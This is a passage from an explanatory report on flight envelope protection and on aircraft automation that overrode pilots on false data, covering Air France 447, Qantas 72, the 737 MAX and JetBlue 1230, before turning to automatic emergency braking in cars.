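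| Pitch | 30° nose-up (25° at low speed), 15° nose-down | Lost |
| Bank | 67° (45° when the angle-of-attack or high-speed protection is active) | Remains or lost, depending on the failure |
| High speed | The nose rises when the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed | An overspeed warning replaces it |

After most triple failures, the aircraft enters direct law, in which the stick moves the control surfaces directly and the crew has only stall and overspeed warnings.

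The 67-degree bank limit corresponds to the load limit of 2.5 g, because the load factor in a level turn is 1 ÷ cos(bank angle), or about 2.5 g at 67 degrees. Airline pilots normally bank no further than 30 degrees. Of the five protections, high-speed protection intervenes most forcefully. It adds a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g, and if the pilot keeps pushing forward, it gradually reduces the nose-down command to zero at about 16 knots above the speed limit.

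### Pulling the stick fully back

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls and loses lift. Suppose a pilot is flying level with the engines at idle and the automatic thrust off:

1. The aircraft slows, and its angle of attack rises to a threshold called alpha prot. The computers stop trimming the nose up. If the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft descends gently at that angle.
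2. If the pilot pulls back instead, the stick now commands an angle of attack. Each stick position corresponds to an angle.
3. Before the aircraft reaches the maximum, a function called alpha floor normally sets the engines to full thrust, wherever the thrust levers are.
4. With the stick fully back, the angle can rise to alpha max, just short of the stall, and no further. The pilot can still make gentle turns.

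Flight envelope protection helps a pilot who has to climb away from a hillside. According to the manual, airline pilots in an emergency tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too hard. In a protected aircraft, they can pull the stick to its stop at once, and the computers will keep the aircraft within its limits.

In a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, a former Airbus test pilot described measuring the benefit of pulling the stick fully back on an A330 in 1999, after an American Airlines aircraft had crashed near Cali, Colombia. Airlines wanted one escape technique for every type of aircraft, a pull-up of about 3 degrees per second. Full back stick gave about 6 degrees per second and cut the time spent below the starting altitude from 7.8 seconds to 5.3. By the time an aircraft using the gentler pull-up had regained that altitude, one using full back stick was 115 feet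 above it.

Unlike Auto GCAS, envelope protection has no map of the terrain and does not start an escape, so the pilot still has to notice the hillside and pull up. But it needs no trigger, because the limit always applies. It helps even a pilot who reacts in time, because nobody can reliably feel how close a wing is to stalling during a hurried pull-up.

The limit has to be set correctly. According to the test pilot, Airbus allowed no more than 0.2 g of shaking at the pilot's seat, because a pilot who felt more might expect a stall and stop pulling as hard on the stick. Pilots from a certification authority then tried a rapid deceleration followed by full back stick, which Airbus had not thought to test, and the engineers had to adjust the settings slightly. They set the final values only after flights with artificial ice shapes on the wings.

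The preset limits cannot adapt to ice or damage. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017) point out in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* that an iced wing can stall at an angle of attack well below the preset maximum. The usual claim that an Airbus cannot stall in normal law therefore holds only when its wings are in roughly the condition they were in during flight tests.

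### Hard limits and soft limits

Inagaki and Sheridan posed the choice between hard and soft protection for cars. Among aircraft makers, Airbus chose hard limits and Boeing chose soft ones. A pilot approaching a limit on the Boeing 777 gets warnings and feels the controls grow heavier, but can keep pulling (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*). The pilot can also take direct control with a guarded switch. Airbus aircraft have no single switch that does this.

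Evans presented the disagreement through two people, one of them Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association. Rogers wanted access to the reserve strength that engineers build into an airframe. The structure has a safety factor of 1.5, so an aircraft with a 2.5 g limit should withstand about 3.75 g. Rogers argued that a pilot facing a mountain would risk bending the aircraft, since "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He proposed a button on the stick that pilots could press twice, adding half a g each time.

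John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an extra half-g could turn an incipient stall into a full one. Pilots would have to train with the button, and there was no data to base the training on. Few pilots ever come near 2.5 g. Lauber also compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which take over from the driver's foot and stop the vehicle better. Rogers answered that pilots can switch anti-skid off.

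The aerodynamics narrow this disagreement. The most load a wing can produce before it stalls is roughly

maximum load factor = (speed ÷ stall speed in level flight)²

An aircraft flying at 1.4 times its stall speed can pull at most about 2 g, even if the computers permit more. It needs about 1.6 times the stall speed to reach 2.5 g and nearly 1.9 times to reach 3.5 g. Rogers's button would therefore have helped only in a fast escape, because the angle of attack is the binding limit in a slow one.

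Rogers had a better argument based on Airbus's own software, which contains a special control law for an aircraft far outside the envelope. The designers evidently thought this could happen despite the protections, for example in the wake of a larger aircraft. Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance. A soft limit lets the pilot exceed it to escape an unforeseen situation, but it also lets a frightened pilot exceed it for no good reason.

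Soft limits also give the pilot more feedback. A Boeing pilot feels the limit approaching, whereas Lombaerts and colleagues list no cue through the stick for any of the Airbus protections.

### China Airlines 006

Evans cites China Airlines flight 006 as an example of a recovery beyond the limit. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when an outboard engine lost thrust. The autopilot countered the resulting roll until it could correct no further, while the aircraft lost speed, then rolled over and dived. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the captain could not stabilise it until 9,500 feet. Aviation Safety Network gives the peak loads as 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet, about twice what an Airbus would allow. The forces tore away large parts of the tail, but the crew landed in San Francisco, and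 only two of the 274 people aboard had serious injuries.

Critics of hard limits argue that an Airbus would have prevented the pilots from making this recovery. Lauber answered that an Airbus would not have gone into the dive. As the speed decayed, the low-speed protection on an A340 would have disconnected the autopilot's altitude hold and made the aircraft descend to regain speed. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine, failure to monitor the instruments and over-reliance on the autopilot, which supports looking at the minutes before the dive.

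But Lauber's answer holds only if the protection works in every autopilot mode, and Airbus had already lost an A330 on a test flight in a mode where it did not. According to the former test pilot, the aircraft was climbing steeply with one engine at idle when the autopilot switched to capturing a preset altitude. Nobody at Airbus had realised that this mode had no angle-of-attack protection. The aircraft stalled too low to recover, and the crew died.

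It is also unclear whether flight 006 needed 5 g. For a pull-out from a vertical dive at constant speed *v* and load factor *n*,

height lost = (*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1))

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At an assumed 250 metres per second, a pull-out at 5 g loses about 4,700 feet and one at 2.5 g about 10,700 feet. Starting from 19,083 feet, the gentler one would have ended more than 8,000 feet above the sea. That assumes a crew that knew which way was up and pulled steadily, so it does not prove that this crew would have survived with a hard limit. It does make the flight a weaker example than critics suppose. In a dive that started lower, the 6,000-foot difference could decide whether anyone lived.

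### Loss of control by aircraft generation

Airbus sorts commercial jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, introduced fly-by-wire and envelope protection. Over the whole period to 2025, the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91 percent lower than the third's. In the last ten years, the fourth generation had no such accidents, while the third had about 0.06 per million flights.

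Chance is unlikely to explain the absence of such accidents among fourth-generation aircraft. These aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so 100 million over the decade is a cautious estimate. At the older generation's rate, they would have had six such accidents, and the probability of having none would be about *e*⁻⁶, or 0.25 percent.

It is harder to determine how much of the difference is due to the protections. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture with part of the long decline in accidents. Comparing the two generations over the same ten years removes some of the effect of those factors, but the newer aircraft may fly for different airlines, on different routes and with better maintenance.

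Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, offer a rough way to separate the effect of envelope protection from that of other changes, because envelope protection has little to do with them. Their fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. If other changes also reduced loss of control by 60 percent, they would have left 40 percent of the old rate. The actual rate is 9 percent of the old one, so the protections would have removed a little over three-quarters of what remained. This estimate is crude because Airbus attributes some of the improvement in excursions to other new technology, and better training may not reduce both kinds of accident equally.

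The figures do not settle the argument over hard limits, because the fourth generation also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of that generation's flights in 2025. The 737 MAX, whose automatic system contributed to two crashes, belongs to the third generation.

Airbus also puts accidents caused mainly by a system failure in a separate category, so a fault in the protections might not be counted under loss of control. The rate of all fatal accidents is a better guide to the net effect. Over the last ten years, it was 0.04 per million flights for the fourth generation, about 70 percent lower than the third generation's 0.14. These rates leave out accidents that investigators have not yet classified, including the June 2025 crash of a 787 that killed 260 people.

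A single year without loss-of-control accidents is weak evidence that envelope protection prevents them. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the entire airline industry had none in 2025, and many of its aircraft have no envelope protection.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an A320 climbing out of New York's LaGuardia Airport struck a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched it in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) examines what the protections contributed.

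The flight envelope protections were available only because the captain departed from the checklist. Immediately after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives a generator. Without it, the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law. The checklist put starting the unit after several attempts to restart the engines, and the crew ran out of time before reaching that step.

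During the descent the aircraft flew more slowly than the captain intended. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that normally leaves an adequate margin above the stall. The ground-proximity alarms, which had priority, probably silenced the spoken low-speed warning. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down.

Below 100 feet the captain began pulling back on the stick to flare, or raise the nose to soften the touchdown, and he held it at its stop for the last two seconds. An Airbus simulation showed that the computers weakened the response to his input. The aircraft hit the water sinking at 12.5 feet per second, with an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below its maximum of 17.5. A technical analysis quoted in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* attributes the weakened response to a part of the control law that damps the phugoid,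 a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed.

The FAA writes in *Airbus SAS A320-214* that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB judged it more favorably, concluding that the aircraft delivered its maximum performance for its weight and configuration, and that the captain could pull fully back without risking a stall. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with 3.5 unused degrees, unless "maximum performance" means the most the control law would allow at that moment.

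A stronger flare might have reduced the damage to the fuselage, but probably not by as much as a higher approach speed would have. The NTSB lists low speed among the causes of the hard touchdown. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, pilots who knew what was coming also hit the water at a steeper angle than the certification work had assumed. In an unprotected aircraft, a full pull at that speed could have caused a stall just above the river. The captain had little way of knowing how the aircraft would respond, because Airbus's training did not explain that the computers can reduce the effect of a pull before the aircraft reaches its maximum angle of attack. The NTSB recommended that the training explain this.

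### Air France 447

Less than five months later, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its protections over the Atlantic, and all 228 people aboard died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

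| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The control law changes from normal to alternate, and the copilot at the controls pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot notes the loss of speed data and mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is valid again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the copilot at the controls selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
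| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The copilot pushes the nose down, and the warning returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In normal law, the computers would have kept the angle of attack below the stall, but on this flight it passed 40 degrees. The left-hand display showed bad data for about half a minute and was correct again before the continuous stall warning began, but the protection did not return.

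The stall warning that replaced the protection then misled the crew. It stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had become invalid, though the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew either took the stall warnings for false alarms or mistook the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed.

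The change of control law also meant that pulling back on the stick, which the protections make safe on an ordinary flight, was fatal on this one. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* advises pilots who need to avoid something to apply full back stick "without any limitation". It also tells them to begin a stall recovery at once if a stall warning sounds, because the protection may have been lost. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they require opposite movements, and a startled crew has to work out which one applies. It is uncertain whether a habit of relying on the protections explains the copilot's inputs.

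Airbus builds its aircraft to keep the protections after any single failure, with separate probes in case one fails. But ice can block all the probes at once, a common-cause failure like the electrical fault that both disoriented an F-16 pilot and disabled Auto GCAS over South Korea. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France knew that the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed that such icing was serious but had decided not to make replacing the probes mandatory.

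The value of a protection depends on whether it works in the situations that threaten the aircraft, so its reliability over all flying hours is a poor measure of that value. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protections are available for 99.99 percent of flying time, but a quarter of the situations in which a crew might stall the aircraft begin with a failure that also disables the protections. They can then prevent at most three-quarters of those stalls. Improving the protections in normal law would not help in the remaining quarter, when pilots must fly without them, which is the kind of flying they have practiced least.

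More adaptable software would not solve this by itself. Lombaerts and colleagues tested a system that recalculates the safe limits in flight to account for ice or damage, and it helped airline pilots in a simulator. But it expresses those limits in terms of airspeed, so it also depends on a reliable airspeed measurement.

The computers on flight 447 had contradictory speeds and no sure way to tell which were right, so they withdrew the protection, just as a ground-avoidance system should not act on a doubtful attitude reading. On Qantas flight 72 and Lufthansa flight 1829, the computers accepted false angle-of-attack readings and pitched the aircraft down against the pilots' commands. Withdrawing the protection more readily when the data look doubtful leaves more crews without it in an emergency, but withdrawing it less readily lets it act more often on wrong data. Reducing both risks at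 once requires more independent measurements.

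## Aircraft that overrode their pilots on false data

The false readings on Qantas flight 72 and Lufthansa flight 1829 got past checks meant to reject them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a different kind of system pushed their noses down because of a single bad sensor on each aircraft. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down in smooth air, probably because of an error inside one of its computers.

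### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed what followed in *In-flight upset* (2011). The A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which send measurements such as airspeed, attitude and angle of attack to the flight control computers. One unit began sending false values in short spikes. The autopilot disconnected, the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings, and two minutes later the nose dropped.

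The faulty unit was probably mislabeling its data, so that the computers could receive an altitude, for example, as an angle of attack. It flagged its attitude data as invalid, but not the false airspeeds and angles of attack it sent.

The computers had a filter to catch such errors:

1. They compared the angle of attack from all three units. If the values were consistent, they used the average of the first and second.
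2. If the first or second value differed sharply from the other two, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they went back to the live readings.

A single brief spike ended before the computers read the live data again. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, they read it and included it in the calculation. For example, averaging a true angle of 2 degrees with a false one of 50 gives 26 degrees, far above the angle at which the aircraft would stall. The computers lowered the nose to recover from a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

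The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The nose fell to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling, including many of the 60 or more passengers who were seated with their belts undone. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, milder pitch-down. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 people seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

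The pilots had no realistic chance of preventing the injuries. They had known for two minutes that something was wrong, but none of the warnings indicated that the computers were about to act on a false angle of attack, and the command lasted less time than most people need to react to a surprise.

Airbus had checked the design in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them found the weakness in the filter. The data unit came from another company, whose safety analysis had not identified this kind of failure, and the unit's self-tests were not designed to detect it. The filter worked very well against the errors its designers had considered, but the ATSB found that they had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. To find the flaw, a tester would have had to send the computers repeated spikes with almost exactly the spacing that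 triggered it.

The failure was also extremely rare. Units of this model had failed this way three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. One of the three cases led to a pitch-down, so an upset was not especially unlikely once a unit had started to fail. It was the only such pitch-down known in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and judged its frequency acceptable under the certification rules. That judgment rests on a single event, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 5 million hours.

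The ATSB never established what triggered the failure. It found that software bugs, hardware faults and electromagnetic interference were unlikely triggers, but it had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Airbus redesigned the filter, and the unit's manufacturer began improving the self-tests.

### Lufthansa 1829

Two of the three units on Qantas 72 gave correct data throughout, but on Lufthansa 1829 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors gave matching false readings.

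The A321 left Bilbao for Munich in the rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 passengers. Recorder data in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* show that the first sensor froze in position at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure, and the second froze at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The third still worked, but a computer that goes by the majority reading will reject the correct sensor as faulty.

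Nothing happened for several minutes, because an angle of a little over 4 degrees is normal in a climb. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower the angle that activates the protection as the Mach number rises. As the A321 climbed, its Mach number rose and this threshold fell towards the frozen readings. At 08:03 the captain noticed that the bands marking the protection on the speed display were rising abnormally. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the co-pilot saw that something was wrong with the speed scale shortly before 31,000 feet and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend.

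The protection normally stops pushing the nose down once the sensors detect that the angle of attack has fallen. The frozen sensors could not detect this, so the push continued. The descent could make the problem worse, since a rising Mach number lowers the threshold further. The forum thread *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)* reproduces a report that even pulling the stick fully back did not correct the pitch-down.

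The aircraft lost 4,000 feet. The BFU found that normal stick inputs could not stop the unwanted protection until the crew switched off two of the three air data units. With only one source left, the computers could no longer compare readings, so they switched to alternate law, which has no such protection. This gave the crew back control, though the same loss of protection had left the crew of Air France 447 exposed to a stall.

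Switching off working computers is an obscure form of manual override, and nothing in the cockpit labels it as one. This crew was experienced, with more than 16,000 flying hours for the captain and nearly 6,500 for the first officer, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015). They also had height to spare. In December 2014 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order that made switching off two units the standard procedure.

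Two angle-of-attack sensors had already frozen together on an A320 in November 2008, during a check flight near Perpignan in France. Water had entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft before the flight, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that it froze at about 32,000 feet. The crew later slowed down at low altitude to test the stall protection, which did not work because the frozen sensors did not register the rising angle. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard. The same fault can also set the protection off.

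A simple calculation shows why three sensors may protect less well than they seem to. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same flight is about

3 × (1 ÷ 10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

Suppose that on one flight in a million, ice blocks two sensors at once. This common-cause failure is more than 30 times as likely as two sensors failing independently, so almost all double failures would come from ice. A fourth sensor of the same kind, mounted in the same place, might freeze along with the others.

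In a later order, the US Department of Transportation required new software for the whole A320 family to detect blocked sensors better, including several blocked at once. It warned that a false activation could cause "a continuous nose-down pitch rate". The software runs on the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), the type of computer investigators would examine after the JetBlue upset.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

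Boeing installed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to correct how the 737 MAX handled, not because pilots react too slowly. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, their casings generate lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which makes the control column feel lighter when certification rules require it to feel heavier. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The two crashes are therefore strong evidence about how much authority a system should have and how many sensors it should need before using it, but poor evidence against giving machines authority in emergencies too fast for people.

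Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load-factor condition, which had served as an independent check. A single angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger the larger movement. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

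MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the sensor showed a high angle, it moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. On the MAX this did not stop MCAS, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling. The only lasting manual override was a pair of cutout switches that removed electric power from the stabiliser. The pilots then had to turn it with a hand wheel.

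Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft was almost new, but New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) notes that its sensor had already given erroneous readings. The evening before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by using the cutout switches, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their written report did not mention the switches. On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

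On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and within a minute one of its angle-of-attack sensors showed about 75 degrees. Boeing had already told airlines how to deal with the fault, and the crew used the cutout switches. But the engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser kept the pilots from turning the hand wheel. They apparently restored the electric power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

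Boeing's safety case depended on pilots acting quickly and correctly. Following FAA guidance, the company assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond within about four seconds. A US congressional inquiry later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it moves it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

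The NTSB found that Boeing tested how pilots coped in a simulator when the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the failed angle-of-attack sensor that could cause this. Such a failure also makes the control column shake as if the aircraft were stalling and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews therefore had to deal with several problems that seemed to contradict each other, while the test pilots had only one. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each in turn. It rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, which made it easier to justify relying on a single sensor. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

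After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the cutout procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and regulators then grounded the fleet of nearly 400 aircraft.

The redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, changed how MCAS uses its sensors and limited its authority. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

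With two sensors, a system can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is right. That is enough for MCAS, because the MAX remains controllable without it and switching it off has little effect. Losing stall protection is more serious for an Airbus crew, so Airbus uses three sensors and accepts the majority reading. This method fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way.

### JetBlue 1230

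On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down while on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The drop lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by France's BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database that reproduces the NTSB's text. Even so, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and a service cart pinned one attendant to the ceiling. The crew diverted to Tampa.

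The flight recorder showed that the elevators had moved, which ruled out turbulence as the cause. Investigators then looked at the two ELACs, the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that the second unit had malfunctioned and that JetBlue replaced it. Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. According to *Single Event Upset*, by Belgium's solar research centre SIDC, these tests ruled out everything except a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

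On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) said the weakness affected only one version of the computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA ordered airlines to go back to the previous software before the next flight. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half of the A320 family in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counted about 550 affected aircraft among the 2,007 on the US register and estimated that each would need three hours of work. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the fix.

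SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause than the Sun, because no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October. Cosmic rays reach airliners all the time, so if one was the cause, the danger did not depend on solar storms.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) offers a guess at how new software, L104, could have made a computer more vulnerable to particles. Airliners, Daniels explains, do not use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, slower and need more power. They rely mainly on redundancy, with several channels doing the same calculation so that the others can outvote a corrupted one. Software can add another layer of protection. On the A380's landing gear system, which Daniels helped to program, the team kept three copies of every critical value so that the computer could detect and restore a corrupted copy.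 Daniels suspects that L104 introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked this kind of backup.

The new functions were safety improvements. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) explains that L104 keeps the flight envelope protections available after certain double failures that would otherwise remove them. L104 also limits how far a pilot can raise the nose in alternate law, which could have helped on a flight like Air France 447. Airbus had a reason to want these functions, since its *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports one significant upset about every two years in data from aircraft in service. If Airbus is right about the JetBlue flight, software meant to extend the protections to more emergencies created a new way to lose control. Going back to the older version removed both the weakness and the extra protection.

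The NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026 did not determine the cause, and the investigation was still open in August. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation theory. They allege that the airline knew of a recurring fault when control passes from one ELAC to the other, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The BEA's notice places the upset during such a switchover, but it relies on preliminary data and does not explain why the switchover happened. A bit flip could have caused the switchover, so the two accounts are compatible.

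Nobody has established that the protection logic was involved. New York magazine writes that the computer suddenly calculated that the angle of attack was too steep, but the NTSB, EASA and Airbus have not said so. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, which suggests the protection was not triggered, because the A320's angle-of-attack protection normally disconnects it. The additions in L104 also mainly concern flight after other failures, and this aircraft had been cruising normally. A corrupted value could have moved the elevators without triggering any protection. The autopilot was flying, so the computer did not override a pilot.

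### Comparing the four

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | 737 MAX | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | One of three data units | Two of three sensors, frozen | The one sensor in use | Probably a computer; no sensor defect found |
| Aircraft exposed | A330s and A340s with the old filter | The A320 family | Nearly 400 | About 6,000 |
| Pilots' means of cancelling | None in the time available | Switching off two air data units | Trim switches briefly, cutout switches for good | None in the time available |
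| How the fault came to light | An accident with 119 injured | An incident without injuries | Two crashes | An incident with 22 injured |

Adding sensors would have helped in only some of these cases. MCAS used only one of the two sensors available. The Qantas computers already had two correct readings but needed a better way of using them. The Lufthansa aircraft needed a sensor that would not freeze along with the others, or software that could recognise a reading that never changes. If a particle did corrupt the JetBlue computer, even perfect sensors would not have helped, and the remedy is to check the computer's output before it reaches the elevators.

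A manual override helped most when the false action lasted longest. The Lufthansa crew had time to find one. The Ethiopian crew also found theirs, but too late for the hand wheel to work. On the Qantas and JetBlue flights, the automation had finished acting before a person could have intervened, so the only effective safeguard was a limit on what it could do in those few seconds. The redesigned MCAS has such a limit, but an Airbus protection cannot easily have one as tight, because a real stall may require the elevators to move far and quickly.

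Fleet size matters because aircraft of the same type share software, so a design error is present on all of them, while a pilot's misjudgment affects one flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault causes an upset once in 100 million flight hours. An aircraft flying eight hours a day would almost certainly never experience it, but a fleet of 6,000 would fly about 17.5 million hours a year and have one upset roughly every six years. Shared software also makes repair faster. Airlines corrected nearly all the affected A320s over a weekend, but they could not have retrained their pilots that quickly.

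In all four cases, engineers learned of the danger from an event in flight rather than from their own checks. Similar events had preceded three of them. The Qantas data unit had failed in the same way in 2006 without upsetting the aircraft, two sensors had frozen together near Perpignan in 2008, and a Lion Air crew had fought MCAS the evening before flight 610. The response to the JetBlue upset was much quicker. Airbus and the regulators acted on 6,000 aircraft within 30 days, when the cause was only suspected and nobody had died.

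## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can overrule far more people than any aircraft system, and almost none of them have trained for it. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to fit it to nearly all their cars, SUVs, vans and pickups. They have now done so, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Because so many cars have AEB, researchers can estimate its benefit from crash records, whereas the US Air Force counts individual rescues for the F-16. Researchers know much less about the crashes that follow when a car brakes for no reason.

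### How emergency braking works

A camera, a radar or both track the road ahead. Software estimates the distance and speed of each object and works out whether the car will hit it. The basic measure of urgency is the time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car at 80 km/h covers 22.2 metres per second, so it is about two seconds from a stationary car 45 metres ahead. As the time to collision shrinks, the system responds in stages:

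1. It sounds an alarm and shows a warning symbol.
2. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force.
3. If the driver does not brake at all, it applies the brakes itself.

The system's advantage lies in the time before braking starts. Suppose that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the system needs 0.3, and that both then slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road:

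| From 80 km/h, with a gap of 45 metres | Driver | System |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 33 m | 7 m |
| Braking distance | 31 m | 31 m |
| Total needed to stop | 64 m | 38 m |
| Result | Hits the stationary car at about 63 km/h | Stops about 7 m short |

The system could wait another third of a second to check that the obstacle is real and still stop the car in time.

How long it can wait depends on speed. Dividing the braking distance by the speed gives the last moment at which full braking still prevents a collision with a stationary object:

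latest time to collision for braking = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

To stop before hitting an obstacle, a car travelling at 40 km/h must start braking at least 0.7 seconds before it would reach it, and a car at 80 km/h at least 1.4 seconds before. Moving two metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Above roughly 50 km/h, an alert driver with a free lane can therefore still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop.

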